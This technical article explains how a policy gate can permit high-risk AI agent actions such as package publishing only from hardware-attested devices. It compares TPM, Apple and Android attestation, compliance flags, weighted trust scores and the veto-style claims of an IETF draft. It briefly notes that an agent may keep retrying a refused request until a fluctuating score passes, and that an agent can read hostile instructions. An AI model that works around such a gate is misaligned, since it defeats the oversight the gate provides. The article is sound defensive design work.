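# Binding high-risk AI agent actions to hardware-attested devices: trust scores, freshness windows and thresholds

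## What a device can prove about itself, and where an agent's action is checked

In device attestation, one computer gives another signed information about which physical machine it is, what software it started with, and whether certain protections are on. The second computer checks the signature and the contents, then decides what the first may do. Companies use attestation mainly to control which laptops and phones can open company mail and files. Windows has included a version since the first release of Windows 10, according to Microsoft's *Device Health Attestation*.

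AI agents give device attestation a further use. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and carries it out by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. Most steps do little harm if they go wrong, but publishing code, moving money or changing access rights can do a great deal. An organisation may want to allow such high-risk actions only from a machine in known condition. A policy gate, a service that stands between the agent and the action, can require proof of that condition. Most such designs for agents date from 2025 and 2026, and they differ on how the gate should use the proof. Some compute a single trust score from several sources and compare it with a threshold. Others require each condition to hold separately, or tie a fresh approval to each action. Which approach makes sense depends largely on what the device's signatures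 and reports can establish.

### One publish request

For example, a coding agent on a developer's company laptop might fix a bug in a software library and then try to publish the new version to a package registry, the server from which other people's machines download the library. A bad release can reach many projects before anyone notices, so the company's policy lists publishing as a high-risk action.

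The agent makes a tool call, a structured request that contains the name of the tool, the package name, the version number and the archive to upload. The request goes to the policy gate, which runs on a company server. The gate looks up the rule for publishing, which requires a genuine company machine, an unmodified operating system and compliance with the company's management rules. The gate then obtains a statement on each requirement. It uploads the archive only if the statements satisfy the rule, using a registry credential that only the gate holds.

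Malware in control of the laptop could skip or alter a gate that ran there, and an agent that held the registry credential could upload without going through any gate. The registry accepts the package because the credential is valid and receives no information about the laptop, so the device check depends entirely on the gate.

### The roles and the two routes

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the standard vocabulary for such checks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as an informational architecture document, not a binding standard. The attester is the device that produces evidence, which consists of signed measurements of itself. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy and with known-good values, then issues a signed conclusion called an attestation result. The relying party applies a second policy to that result and acts on it. In the example,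 the laptop is the attester, the gate is the relying party, and the verifier is a service that Microsoft, Apple or the company itself runs.

The verifier's policy defines what counts as a healthy laptop, and a separate policy at the gate defines what a healthy laptop may do. The two policies may have different owners.

The verifier has never examined the chip inside this particular laptop, so it also relies on what Birkholz and colleagues call an endorser. The endorser is typically the manufacturer, which vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, for example with a certificate for a key whose private half exists only inside the hardware.

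Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. On the passport route, the laptop sends its evidence to the verifier, receives an attestation result, stores it, and presents it to the gate with the publish request. It can also present the same result to other relying parties. On the background-check route, the laptop sends its evidence to the gate, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result directly. The passport route doesn't require the gate to call the verifier on every publish, but the result describes the laptop as it was when the verifier checked the evidence, so the gate needs a limit on the result's age, which it can enforce with timestamps or one-time random values. The background-check route requires a call to the verifier for each request and exposes the evidence, which may include identifying details, to the gate.

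According to the same account, a passport check can fail in three ways: the verifier rejects the evidence, the relying party rejects the result, or the verifier is unreachable. The third failure gives no information about the laptop, but the gate still has to allow or refuse the publish action.

### Hardware: measured boot, the Secure Enclave and key attestation

On a Windows laptop, the hardware source is usually the TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security processor that holds keys and signs records of what the machine has loaded. Measuring a piece of software means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The record begins at startup, when each stage measures the next before running it, so no stage has to measure itself. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel.

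The hashes go into registers inside the TPM, the platform configuration registers. Ordinary software cannot write a chosen value into the registers that hold the boot record. It can only extend them, by a rule that Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes as hash-chaining:

new register value = H(old register value ‖ new measurement)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. If the register starts at zero and the machine measures a bootloader *b* and then a kernel *k*, the register holds H(H(0 ‖ *b*) ‖ *k*). Malware that loads afterwards can add more measurements, but it has no practical way to find an input that returns the register to the value it holds after a clean start.

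When the verifier requests evidence, the TPM signs the register values, producing a quote. The laptop sends the quote with a log of every measured event. As Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes, the attestation service replays the log, recomputing the chain from the listed events, and checks that the result matches the signed registers. If malware deletes its own entry from the log, the two no longer match. The service also checks that the signing key belongs to an authenticated TPM, then that the security features are in their expected states. The verifier's policy can specify which registers a quote must include, as Microsoft's policy format allows, so a device cannot omit a register that would reveal a problem.

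The TPM signs the quote with an attestation key, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the TPM through a separate endorsement key. Microsoft's *DHA-Enabled Client Details* requires both keys and their certificates to be in place before the first attestation. Microsoft also documents that a company running the Windows attestation service on its own server can delete the certificate chains of TPM makers it does not trust.

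Suppose the laptop started on Monday and the agent wants to publish on Thursday. The TPM can sign a new quote on Thursday, but the boot measurements in it date from Monday. If someone exploited a hole in the running kernel on Wednesday, the kernel's recorded hash would be unchanged and the quote would still pass.

A second gap, at the bottom of the chain, is that a TPM does not inspect anything. Birkholz and colleagues note that another component has to feed it the measurements, and that the two together make up the attesting part of the device. If the first component is corrupt, it can run a bad bootloader and report the hash of a good one, and the TPM will sign the false record. Uncompromised machines can also fail. Microsoft's readiness tool labels some machines "possibly attestable" because a register problem occurred during boot, and Microsoft advises restarting them, then contacting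 the vendor if that doesn't help. A failed quote is therefore enough reason to refuse a publish action, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Macs instead use Apple's Managed Device Attestation, which relies on the Secure Enclave, a separate processor in Apple's own chips that protects keys. On Macs, it requires Apple silicon and macOS 14 or later. A company's device management service sends the Mac a random freshness code. The Mac then requests an attestation from Apple's servers, which return a certificate that chains up to an Apple root. The certificate can include the serial number, operating system version and secure boot setting. It can also show whether the Mac permits third-party kernel extensions and whether System Integrity Protection, which guards system files against changes, is on.

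The company receives named properties signed by Apple. It gets no boot log to replay and cannot check the boot files against stricter reference values of its own. In the terms of RFC 9334, Apple's servers do most of the verifier's work and the company accepts their conclusion. This is simpler than handling TPM logs, but it makes the company wholly dependent on Apple's judgement of those properties. When an attestation fails, the company cannot tell whether the cause is a network fault, a compromised Mac or counterfeit hardware. Apple explains that the device's response omits the cause because the only available explanation would come from the device itself.

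If the developer confirms the publish on an Android phone, the service can use key attestation, one of the checks listed in Google's *Security posture signals*. This lets the service verify that the phone generated a credential in secure hardware and keeps it there. The secure hardware signs the attestation record, which can also include properties of the device. The attestation is mainly about where the credential is kept, so a service that wants to know more about the phone has to read those properties or use other signals.

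### Operating system: boot state, patches and loaded files

Some facts about the operating system come from the hardware record. According to Citrix, whose management product reads Windows health certificates, the certificates show whether Secure Boot and code integrity were enabled, whether the early antimalware driver loaded, and whether kernel debugging, test signing or safe mode was on. The last three are useful for a publish rule, because a developer's laptop may be genuine and still give an attacker an easy way into the running system if kernel debugging is enabled.

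The patch level comes from more mixed sources. Apple's certificate includes the operating system version, so Apple signs it. Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, can require a minimum Windows version, but Microsoft's *Device compliance settings for Windows in Intune* lists that rule under device properties, separately from the settings that use health attestation. On Android, Google's sample code for one kind of patch level, covering the separately updated system modules, reads a version string with an ordinary software call to the package manager, so on a compromised phone the string comes from the system being checked.

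Measurement can continue after boot. Birkholz and colleagues describe a third layer in which the kernel measures an application before it starts. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can do this by hashing files as the system loads them, and it can extend a TPM register with the results. In the example, it could record that the laptop ran an altered copy of the agent's program. It would not detect that an unaltered agent had read hostile instructions.

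Another approach is Windows code integrity, which validates drivers and system files each time they load into memory. The health certificate shows that this feature was enabled, but it does not list everything the laptop has loaded, so a harmful driver with a valid signature can load without appearing in the certificate.

Google's Play Integrity service gives apps a verdict on the device, the app, its licence and its environment, including the findings of Google's malware scanner, Play Protect. The verdict is more an attestation result than evidence, because Google has already drawn the conclusion. It is available for phones that no company manages, so a good verdict does not show that the phone belongs to the developer's employer.

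### Management compliance: a record in a database

The device-management service checks whether the laptop belongs to the company and follows its rules. Intune does this for many Windows laptops, and Jamf Pro does it for many Macs. Administrators write rules about disk encryption, antivirus software, version numbers and the like. The service collects reports from each device, compares them with the rules and records a status.

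That status combines two kinds of report without showing which kind each check used. Intune's requirements for BitLocker (Windows' disk encryption), Secure Boot and code integrity use health attestation, which relies on the TPM. Its general encryption, antivirus and antispyware checks use a status interface in Windows, so they rely on the operating system's own report. Even the rule that a laptop must have a TPM relies on such a report, because Intune accepts any reported TPM version above zero without a signature from the chip.

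Microsoft's *Support tip* (2023) compares the two ways to check encryption and calls the attested one more secure. It also takes more steps:

1. At boot, the laptop sends its boot data to the attestation service.
2. The service returns an encrypted block of data.
3. Later, Intune requests the laptop's health data.
4. The laptop answers with the encrypted and signed data.
5. Intune posts this to the attestation service.
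6. The service reviews it and returns a report.

The exchange combines the two routes in RFC 9334. The laptop stores the block, much as on the passport route (Microsoft mentions a local cache), but Intune has to send the data back to the verifier to be read.

The attested check captures BitLocker's state only at boot, so a laptop that finishes encrypting its disk on Tuesday stays noncompliant until it restarts. Presumably, if someone turns BitLocker off on Tuesday, the measurement from Monday's boot also still shows it on. A software report can pick up the change sooner, if the report is accurate. A company that wants to guard against false reports and learn of changes promptly has reason to run both checks.

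Administrators can also add custom checks. Davis (2022), a product manager for Intune, describes how a script on the laptop reports the settings it finds, while a separate file defines the acceptable values. Malware with full control of the laptop could return any of those values. The record can also be wrong without malware. A blog post by Patch My PC, a software vendor, recounts a case from some years ago in which a laptop still showed as compliant after someone had disabled BitLocker. The management software had cached the earlier answer, and Intune could evaluate only the last report it had received. This is one vendor's anecdote about an older version, but the service still evaluates reports, and the laptop can change between them.

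The gate reads something much simpler than any of this, a true-or-false field named isCompliant on each laptop's record in Entra ID, Microsoft's device directory. According to Microsoft's documentation, only Intune, or an approved management app in the case of Windows, can update the field. Another field gives the time at which the device stops counting as compliant. A gate that reads only isCompliant misses the more detailed record in Intune. Microsoft's *deviceComplianceDeviceStatus resource type* lists eight possible statuses for that record, including error, conflict and unknown, along with the time of the last report and the end of any grace period.

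When Jamf manages a Mac, the flag passes through more systems. Jamf computes compliance from smart groups and sends the status to a connector in Intune, which forwards it to Entra ID. Jamf's *Steps to Complete Microsoft Enterprise Compliance* calls this status a "compliant / not compliant" flag. The flag the gate reads is Jamf's conclusion, stored in Microsoft's database, and it contains no signature from the Mac's Secure Enclave.

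The flag is still useful, because a compromised laptop cannot write to the directory. To change the field directly, an attacker would have to break into the management service or an administrator's account. But it is easier to send false reports so that the service sets the flag wrongly, and the directory's access controls do not prevent that. Newer products partly address this. Jamf's *Attested Device Compliance for Microsoft Entra*, the vendor's account of its own product, describes a design that signals a Mac's management and compliance state at login, over a network connection backed by Apple's attestation. By that account, the attestation strengthens the proof of which Mac is connecting, but the compliance state still appears to be Jamf's own assessment.

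| Source | Who stands behind it | What it covers | Moment it describes | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | TPM, with its manufacturer's endorsement | Boot files and boot settings | Last start | Attacks on the running system; a corrupt first component |
| Apple attestation | Apple's servers | Identity, versions, selected protections | When Apple issues it; the device may return a cached copy | Anything outside the listed properties |
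| Android key attestation | The phone's secure hardware | Origin and storage of a key, some device properties | When the phone creates the record | Later changes to the phone |
| Play Integrity | Google | Device, app and environment | When an app requests a verdict | Whether the company manages the phone |
| Compliance flag | The management service and its directory | The company's own rules | Last report, or last boot for attested settings | False reports; changes since the last report |

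### Why a hardware-bound key is not a health check

A password, an access token or an ordinary key file is data, so anyone who copies it can use it from anywhere. Agents are badly exposed to this risk. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey finding that 45.6 per cent of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are secret strings that work for any program holding them. Only 21.9 per cent treat an agent as an identity of its own. If the gate in the example accepted such a key, a thief could copy it from the laptop and send publish requests from another country.

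A hardware-bound key is a private key that secure hardware generates and never releases. For each publish request, the gate sends the laptop a random value, the laptop's hardware signs it, and the gate checks the signature against the public key it already has on record for that laptop. A thief who copies the whole disk still cannot produce the signature on another machine.

According to Apple, the Mac's operating system stores only a wrapped secret. To derive the private key, the Secure Enclave must combine that secret with random data in its own protected storage and another key, both unique to that Enclave. When someone erases the Mac, the Enclave destroys the random data, so restoring a backup does not recover the private key, even on the same machine.

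All of this establishes which machine signed, but not what condition the machine is in. Malware running on the developer's laptop does not need to extract the key if it can get the system to request a signature in the normal way, and a laptop that is months behind on patches signs just as well as an updated one. A certificate can make identity and condition easy to confuse. Apple lets a company check a Mac's security settings before issuing a certificate for its hardware-bound key. That certificate records that the Mac met the standard on the day of issue, but the key keeps working if someone later turns System Integrity Protection off. Apple suggests, as one option, using the certificate for authentication and continuing to check the device's properties separately.

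A health result without a key has the opposite weakness, because another machine might present it as its own. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft still in progress, therefore separates three kinds of information that the relying party needs before it acts: identity evidence, claims about trustworthiness and proof of freshness. On the passport route, the draft requires the device's attesting hardware or software to add its own signature over the verifier's, which ties the result to the machine the verifier examined.

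A hardware-bound key also lets the gate distinguish the coding agent on this laptop from a copy on another machine. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can copy a model's weights and run many instances at once, and that without hardware binding there is no way to enforce that an instance is unique. The gate still can't distinguish the agent from a second agent on the same laptop, or from the developer, if all of them can use the same key.

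## The case for a weighted trust score

When the coding agent asks to publish, the three statements about the laptop may conflict. For example, the TPM quote may be clean while the operating system is two patches behind and the management service has recorded a fault in the antivirus software. One way to decide is to score each statement, take an average weighted by how much each source matters, and compare the result with a minimum for publishing.

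Zero trust means checking every request, including those from inside the company network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards institute, compares weighted scoring with its main alternative, a criteria-based policy, under which a request succeeds only if it meets every condition for the resource. A score-based policy computes a confidence level from the values of its data sources, using a weight the company sets for each, and compares it with the resource's own threshold. Below the threshold, the policy can refuse the request or allow less, such as reading a file but not writing to it.

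### Mixed fleets and partial evidence

The usual argument for a score is that Windows laptops, Macs and Android phones each supply different evidence. A company with four kinds of device and five classes of action could need twenty sets of rules. With a score, it writes four conversions from evidence to numbers and five thresholds.

The company could get the same saving without averaging by converting each platform's evidence into the same three yes-or-no answers and requiring all three to be yes. Unlike that rule, a score lets strong evidence from one source make up for a moderate weakness elsewhere. If each of the three component results can take five levels, there are 125 combinations, and a company that wanted such trade-offs without a score would have to state which ones it accepts. With a score, it only has to set three weights and a threshold, which determine whether each combination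 is accepted.

Evidence is also often incomplete or middling for innocent reasons. Some uncompromised Windows machines fail attestation until they restart, and a patch may be a few days late because the developer was travelling. If the system requires every check to pass, it refuses such a laptop. With a weighted score, it can block publishing but still allow reading, so the developer keeps working while someone fixes the fault.

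NIST adds that a score adapts to changing factors faster than static policies that administrators edit by hand. But this claim is about scores that also consider a requester's recent history, so it is weaker support for a score built from three device results at one moment.

### The formula and a worked example

For the example, the trust score is

S = w1·hardware + w2·OS + w3·compliance, with w1 + w2 + w3 = 1

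S is a weighted average of three component results, each between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1 and can't exceed the best result or fall below the worst.

Suppose the company sets the weights at 0.40 for hardware, 0.35 for the operating system and 0.25 for management compliance. The gate lets the agent read company code at a score of 0.50 or more, and publish at 0.75 or more. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any product or standard.

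A fully healthy laptop has three results of 1.0, so S = 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.00, and the agent can do both. A second laptop has results of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7:

S = 0.40 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.400 + 0.210 + 0.175 = 0.785

The agent on this laptop can also publish, but its score is only 0.035 above the threshold. If more patches fall due and the operating system result drops to 0.5, S falls to exactly 0.75 and publishing is still allowed. If that result drops to 0.4, S falls to 0.715 and the gate blocks the upload, though the agent can still read the code and prepare the release.

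The formula doesn't specify how to arrive at a component result like 0.6. A TPM quote either verifies or doesn't, so the hardware result will mostly be 0 or 1. Patch level is a matter of degree, so the company has to decide how much a month's delay should lower the result. It therefore makes two sets of judgements, one when it converts evidence into component results and another when it sets the weights.

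The score also needs a rule for missing results. Suppose the management service returns no status for the second laptop. If the gate counts the missing result as zero, S falls to 0.61 and the agent can read but not publish. If the gate instead drops the compliance term and divides by the sum of the remaining weights, S becomes 0.61 / 0.75, or about 0.81. The laptop scored only 0.785 with its compliance report, so under the second rule a laptop can score higher with no report than with a mediocre one. Counting a missing result as zero is therefore safer for high-risk actions.

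*Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (2024) allows a company to leave out inputs that don't apply to it and adjust the threshold accordingly. This is reasonable when the company makes these changes in advance for a whole class of machines, because no single laptop can then gain an advantage by not reporting an input.

Existing products show how evidence goes missing and how a gate can respond. Ping Identity's *Using the PingID Device Trust agent* describes a check that rates risk only as low or high. The rating is high if verification fails or if the software isn't running on the laptop. Okta, whose login service can read CrowdStrike's device score, tells administrators who are troubleshooting to confirm that CrowdStrike has enabled the feature, that the score file is where the plugin looks for it, and that caching is on. A problem with any of these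 can presumably leave a healthy laptop without a score.

### Products that score devices

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells the best-documented device score, called Zero Trust Assessment. According to CrowdStrike (2023), its Falcon sensor, a monitoring program that runs on each machine, calculates a score from 1 to 100 and writes it to a local file at intervals and when the configuration changes. The score is based on operating system settings, including built-in protections and mitigations for known vulnerabilities, and on the sensor's own settings, such as which prevention policies are on.

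Elsewhere, CrowdStrike says there are more than 120 settings and lists support for Windows, macOS and Linux. In the 2023 account, however, the operating system group applied only to Windows and macOS, so a Linux laptop's score came from the sensor's settings alone. An 80 on Linux therefore did not cover the same things as an 80 on Windows, and a single scale makes a mixed fleet look more comparable than it is.

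CrowdStrike does not define a good score. In its demonstration, a gate in front of a private application required a score above 80 and blocked a test machine that scored 26. After an administrator turned on stronger prevention policies in the sensor, the machine scored 85 and the gate let it through. The change shows that the score partly measures how much of CrowdStrike's own product a customer has switched on, though the machine may well have been safer too.

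Other vendors also use CrowdStrike's score. SonicWall's *CrowdStrike Integration* lists a moderate setting of 65 and a strict one of 75, which it attributes to CrowdStrike's recommendations. A laptop scoring 78 would pass SonicWall's strict setting but fail the threshold in CrowdStrike's demonstration. SonicWall says it does not know how CrowdStrike determines the score. CrowdStrike sometimes revises the calculation, for example when it releases a new prevention policy, so a laptop's score can change without any change to the laptop. A fixed threshold may therefore admit different machines over time.

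CrowdStrike's developer reference, *Zero Trust Assessment*, gives no weights or cut-offs. It describes a way to search for machines by score range, which a company could use to count how many laptops a proposed threshold would exclude before enforcing it. A sample response in SonicWall's documentation lists separate values for the operating system and the sensor configuration alongside the overall score, so a gate could use those values as well as the total.

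Some products let the customer set the weights. In SonicWall's *Trust Scoring*, an administrator decides how much each failed check lowers a device's trust level. ManageEngine's *Configuring Trust Score Parameters for Zero Trust Approach* describes a product for controlling privileged accounts that scores users and resources on nineteen parameters.

A company could use CrowdStrike's score as part of S, but not as a replacement for it. The inputs CrowdStrike lists are settings that its software reads, and they do not include a TPM quote. The score can therefore contribute to the operating system and compliance terms, but not to the hardware term.

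### Schemes that score agents

The newer schemes for AI agents use similar arithmetic, but they mostly score an agent's record of behaviour. A good record gives no information about whether someone has since tampered with the device.

*ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that proposes a protocol for trust between agents and services, defines a score from 0 to 100. The score has five inputs: whether the agent's code or configuration matches its declared specification, how often its past actions succeeded, how consistent its behaviour is, how long it has operated, and its history of anomalies. Each input has a weight of 0.20, but an operator may change the weights as long as they sum to 1 and none exceeds 0.40. Bonuses and penalties then adjust the total, such as +0.5 for a successful action and −5 for an anomaly. The result places the agent in one of five levels, each with a spending limit.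 Moving from 59 to 60 points raises an agent's limit from $100 to $1,000 per payment.

Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* comes closest to setting one threshold per action class. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting agents to tools, and Microsoft's trust proxy sits between them. Scores run from 0 to 1000, and each tool can have its own minimum. In the guide's examples, the default minimum is 300, writing a file needs 800 and deploying software needs 900. New agents start at 500, so a new coding agent could not deploy anything. An agent gains 10 points for each success and loses 20 for each failure. If those points apply directly to the overall score, a new agent would need forty successes in a row to reach 900.

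In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, the score covers an agent's last 50 actions and places it in one of four tiers. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, where it can only read and list. In the second tier it can write, but a person must approve high-risk actions. One of the score's inputs, called compliance, covers the quality of the agent's reasoning and its adherence to guardrails, and is unrelated to device management.

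*KYA* (2026) instead adds up risk points, so a higher score is worse, and an agent at 85 or above needs explicit approval from the company's governance staff. In its example, a risk-review agent scores 77. Running without supervision adds 30 points, the largest factor, and handling financial data adds 20. The software returns this breakdown with every score. This is a strength of additive scores, because a developer whose request fails can see which factor to fix.

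| Scheme | What it scores | Scale | Inputs and weights | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Devices | 1–100 | Operating system and sensor settings; weights not published | None official; above 80 in a demonstration |
| Sharif | Agents | 0–100 | Five inputs at 0.20 each, then bonuses and penalties | Levels start at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 |
| Microsoft | Agents | 0–1000 | Competence, integrity, availability, predictability, transparency | Per tool: 300 by default, 800 to write files, 900 to deploy |
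| AWS | Agents | 0–100 | Accuracy 25%; safety, consistency and compliance 20% each; efficiency 15% | Tiers start at 0, 41, 71 and 91 |
| *KYA* | Agents | Up to 100; higher is riskier | Points for tools, data, autonomy and origin | Approval needed from 85 |

The score-based designs from Sharif, Microsoft and AWS all include rules that override the total score. Sharif's protocol has a switch that stops an agent whatever its level, Microsoft's proxy can block a tool entirely, and AWS sets a separate minimum for safety.

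### Flapping near a threshold

A device whose score stays close to a threshold can repeatedly gain and lose access, which engineers call flapping. The second laptop, for example, has a score of 0.785. Each morning its antivirus definitions go out of date and the compliance result falls from 0.7 to 0.5, which lowers S to 0.735. An hour later the definitions update and S returns to 0.785. The agent can't publish during that hour, although nothing important about the laptop has changed.

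For a person this is mainly a nuisance, but an agent may retry a refused request until it succeeds, in which case the laptop's score only has to reach the threshold briefly. Flapping can also interrupt a job halfway, for example after the agent has published one of two packages that depend on each other.

AWS's remedy is hysteresis, setting a higher mark for gaining access than for losing it. An agent enters a tier only when its score is 5 points above the tier's floor, and it drops out at the floor. The third tier starts at 71, so an agent needs 76 to enter it. In the laptop example, the equivalent would be to grant the right to publish at 0.80 and withdraw it below 0.75. The second laptop would lose that right when its score fell to 0.735, and it wouldn't regain it on returning to 0.785, because someone would first have to improve the laptop enough to raise its score to 0.80.

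AWS states that this rule stops an agent at a boundary from switching back and forth between levels. The 5-point gap alone guarantees this only when the score swings by less than the gap. A laptop whose score moved between 0.82 and 0.745 would still gain and lose access each day. AWS also requires the score to stay above the promotion threshold for the whole window of 50 actions. Sharif instead recommends keeping an agent under its old limits for 24 hours after a promotion, while demotion is immediate. A device gate could use either approach, for instance by requiring several good measurements in a row before it restores publishing.

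The drawback is that the gate has to store each laptop's history. Two laptops with identical evidence and a score of 0.785 can get different decisions because one was above 0.80 last week and the other never was. This loses some of the simplicity that made the score attractive, and a developer may find the refusal hard to understand.

### Where the weights come from

Nam, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture*, surveyed 50 studies that compute trust for zero-trust systems and found that half used a weighted sum. They attribute this to the method being simple to build, easy to interpret and fast enough to run on every request, whereas machine-learning models can represent more but need more computation. They also found that 68 per cent of the studies built their own simulations for training and testing, so the method's popularity is much better evidence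 that it is convenient than that it makes the right decisions on real laptops.

The weights have little justification. *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* reviews earlier academic work and finds fixed weights with little explanation. Its authors knew of no general model for setting weights and propose one in which each weight depends on four values. Security experts at each company are to supply those values, so the weights still depend on expert judgement. Sharif gives no reason for the equal split in *ATTP*, and AWS offers its percentages as a starting template.

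*AgentAudit* (2026) is an exception. It scores agents from 0 to 100 on ten measures and explains its choices. Following instructions and using tools correctly carry the highest weights, 0.15 each, because a failure at either stage invalidates every later stage. Keeping to the expected sequence of steps gets only 0.06, because a departure may not be an error. This is a sensible argument about which measures should count for more, but it doesn't show that 0.15 is a better weight than 0.20.

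The choice of weights matters most for laptops with mixed results, which are the ones a company would want a score for. With three equal weights, the second laptop scores about 0.767 and can still publish. With weights of 0.25 for hardware, 0.40 for the operating system and 0.35 for compliance, which are no less plausible than the original set, it scores 0.735 and can't. Whatever the weights, a laptop passes if all three results are above 0.75 and fails if all three are below.

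NIST expects companies to adjust weights and thresholds during an initial tuning phase, when the system refuses requests that it should approve. This can remove obvious mistakes, but tuning that relies on complaints will tend to loosen the policy, because developers complain when the gate wrongly refuses a release, while a wrong approval may go unnoticed for months. A company could instead fit the weights to records of which laptops later proved to be compromised, but few would have enough confirmed cases.

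No published study appears to have tested a composite device score as a gate for agents' actions. There are no known figures for how often such a gate would stop a compromised laptop or refuse a sound one, and no measured basis for any particular weights. Related work on agents uses attestation without a score. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), tested in simulation, refuses to run an agent if its model, tools or system prompt differ from the approved versions, but it does not measure the host machine. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes attaching a fresh attestation result to the signed record of each action, so that a later reviewer can check the machine's state as well as the authorisation.

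## The case for separate conditions that must all hold

The argument for separate conditions is that checks of hardware, operating system and management compliance measure different things, while a weighted score treats them as amounts of a single quantity. A TPM quote helps establish whether the laptop started approved software, and the compliance flag helps establish whether it follows the company's rules. Disk encryption doesn't make an altered kernel less dangerous, so passing the encryption check shouldn't make up for failing the kernel check. On this view, the gate should receive each result separately, and the policy for each action should name the results it requires.

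Separate conditions are also easier to discuss. A security team can debate a rule such as "no critical patch more than 30 days late", and a developer whose device fails it knows what to install. A trust-score threshold of 0.75 is much harder to debate because its meaning depends on weights that nobody has measured. Conditions still need cut-offs, but each cut-off, like the 30 days, refers to something a person can check.

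### Eight claims in four tiers

The IETF draft by Voit and colleagues, usually shortened to AR4SI, provides a vocabulary for separate results. Version 10, dated 18 May 2026 with an expiry date of 19 November 2026, appears to be the latest. IETF drafts lapse after six months, and version 9 lapsed before version 10 appeared, so expiry doesn't mean the working group has abandoned the text. But the draft is unfinished, and its security and privacy sections contain only placeholders.

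The draft leaves the interpretation of vendor-specific evidence to the verifier, which returns up to eight claims about the device.

| Claim | What the verifier assesses | Support on a device with only a TPM |
|---|---|---|
| instance-identity | Whether this is a particular known device | Optional |
| hardware | Whether hardware and firmware are genuine | Yes |
| executables | Which programs, scripts and files have loaded into memory | Yes |
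| configuration | Whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities | Optional |
| file-system | Whether chosen directories hold only approved files | Possible but unlikely |
| storage-opaque | Whether the device encrypts its stored secrets | Minimal |
| runtime-opaque | Whether other software on the machine can see into protected memory | Unsuitable |
| sourced-data | Whether data from other systems came from attested sources | Unsuitable |

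Each claim falls into one of four tiers. *Affirming* means the verifier supports the claim, *warning* means it has found a problem, and *contraindicated* means it considers the device untrustworthy in that respect. *None* means it has reached no conclusion, perhaps because the evidence was insufficient or the verifier malfunctioned.

Within a tier, an integer gives the reason. For executables, 2 means only approved software has loaded during and after boot, while 3 means only approved programs loaded during boot. A 33 means memory contains something the verifier doesn't recognise, and a 96 means it contains something the verifier considers untrustworthy. The value −1 is in the none tier and means the verifier malfunctioned. All other negative integers are for reasons outside the standard list and fall into the affirming, warning and contraindicated tiers.

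These integers are codes, so averaging them gives meaningless results. The values 2 and −2 are both affirming, and 97 and −97 are both contraindicated, but each pair averages to 0, the code for no claim. A company could assign its own numbers to the tiers, such as 1 for affirming and 0.5 for warning, and average those, but this would create a trust score with weights and values that the draft does not supply.

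The verifier must give each claim a single value from the worst tier that applies, checking first for contraindicated, then warning, then affirming. If the laptop in the example started an approved kernel and later loaded one unrecognised driver, and the verifier can see both, the executables claim is 33 rather than 3. But a serious fault can hide a lesser one under the same claim, so a developer may fix the first and then run into the second. The draft allows a verifier to attach supplementary evidence, which could list both.

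### How a device qualifies

Under the procedure that Voit and colleagues suggest, the relying party decides which claims are mandatory and which can disqualify a device. The device qualifies if every mandatory claim is affirming and no disqualifying claim is contraindicated:

allow = (every mandatory claim is affirming) AND (no disqualifying claim is contraindicated)

Each requirement is a veto condition, meaning that failing it blocks the action whatever the other results are. The mandatory requirement is stricter, because a warning or a missing result is enough to fail it. Under the draft, relying parties are to treat a value of 0 exactly like an absent claim, and an absent claim is not affirming, so a laptop can't improve its chances by withholding a report. Withholding can help if a claim appears only on the disqualifying list, because a missing file-system claim, for example, can't be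 contraindicated. A company that depends on a result should therefore make it mandatory.

It should not make all eight claims mandatory, though. A TPM can't support the runtime-opaque or sourced-data claims, so requiring them would exclude every ordinary laptop. The draft advises relying parties to discard any claim that the device's hardware can't support or that they don't accept from that particular verifier.

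The order of checking also matters, because software measurements are only as reliable as the hardware that recorded them. In the draft's sample procedure for TPM devices, the verifier assesses the hardware first and stops if the result is neither affirming nor a warning. It then issues no claim about the software, so a policy that requires an affirming executables claim refuses the device.

Separate conditions still require judgement. Under this draft, the verifier decides when a late patch turns an affirming configuration into a warning. The draft doesn't require the verifier to show how it reached a claim, so two verifiers could affirm the same claim after different checks. A company that relies on an outside verifier needs to know what that verifier checks before affirming a claim.

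### One overall status from several claims

Some services will want a single answer anyway. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a message format that contains the AR4SI claims and an overall status, which is one of the same four tiers. The status must be no better than the worst claim. In the paper's example, a device has a recognised identity (2), genuine hardware (2) and contraindicated software in memory (96), so its status is contraindicated. Averaging the three codes would give about 33, which is in the warning tier.

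The rule sets a ceiling on the status, and a verifier may report a lower one. *ear 0.5.0*, the docs.rs documentation for a Rust library that implements the format, describes the status as typically the lowest tier among the verifier's claims. Improving any component raises a weighted sum, but the status can rise only after someone fixes the worst claim, so better hardware evidence doesn't raise the status of a device with bad software.

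But the status can be good because the verifier checked very little. In another of the draft's examples, a device has two parts, one of which is a protected environment that runs a workload. The verifier affirms that environment's identity and makes no other claim about it, yet the environment's status is "affirming". Fossati and colleagues explain that the verifier may have no reference values for the workload, in which case the relying party has to complete the assessment. A gate that read only the status could accept a laptop whose operating system the verifier had not checked.

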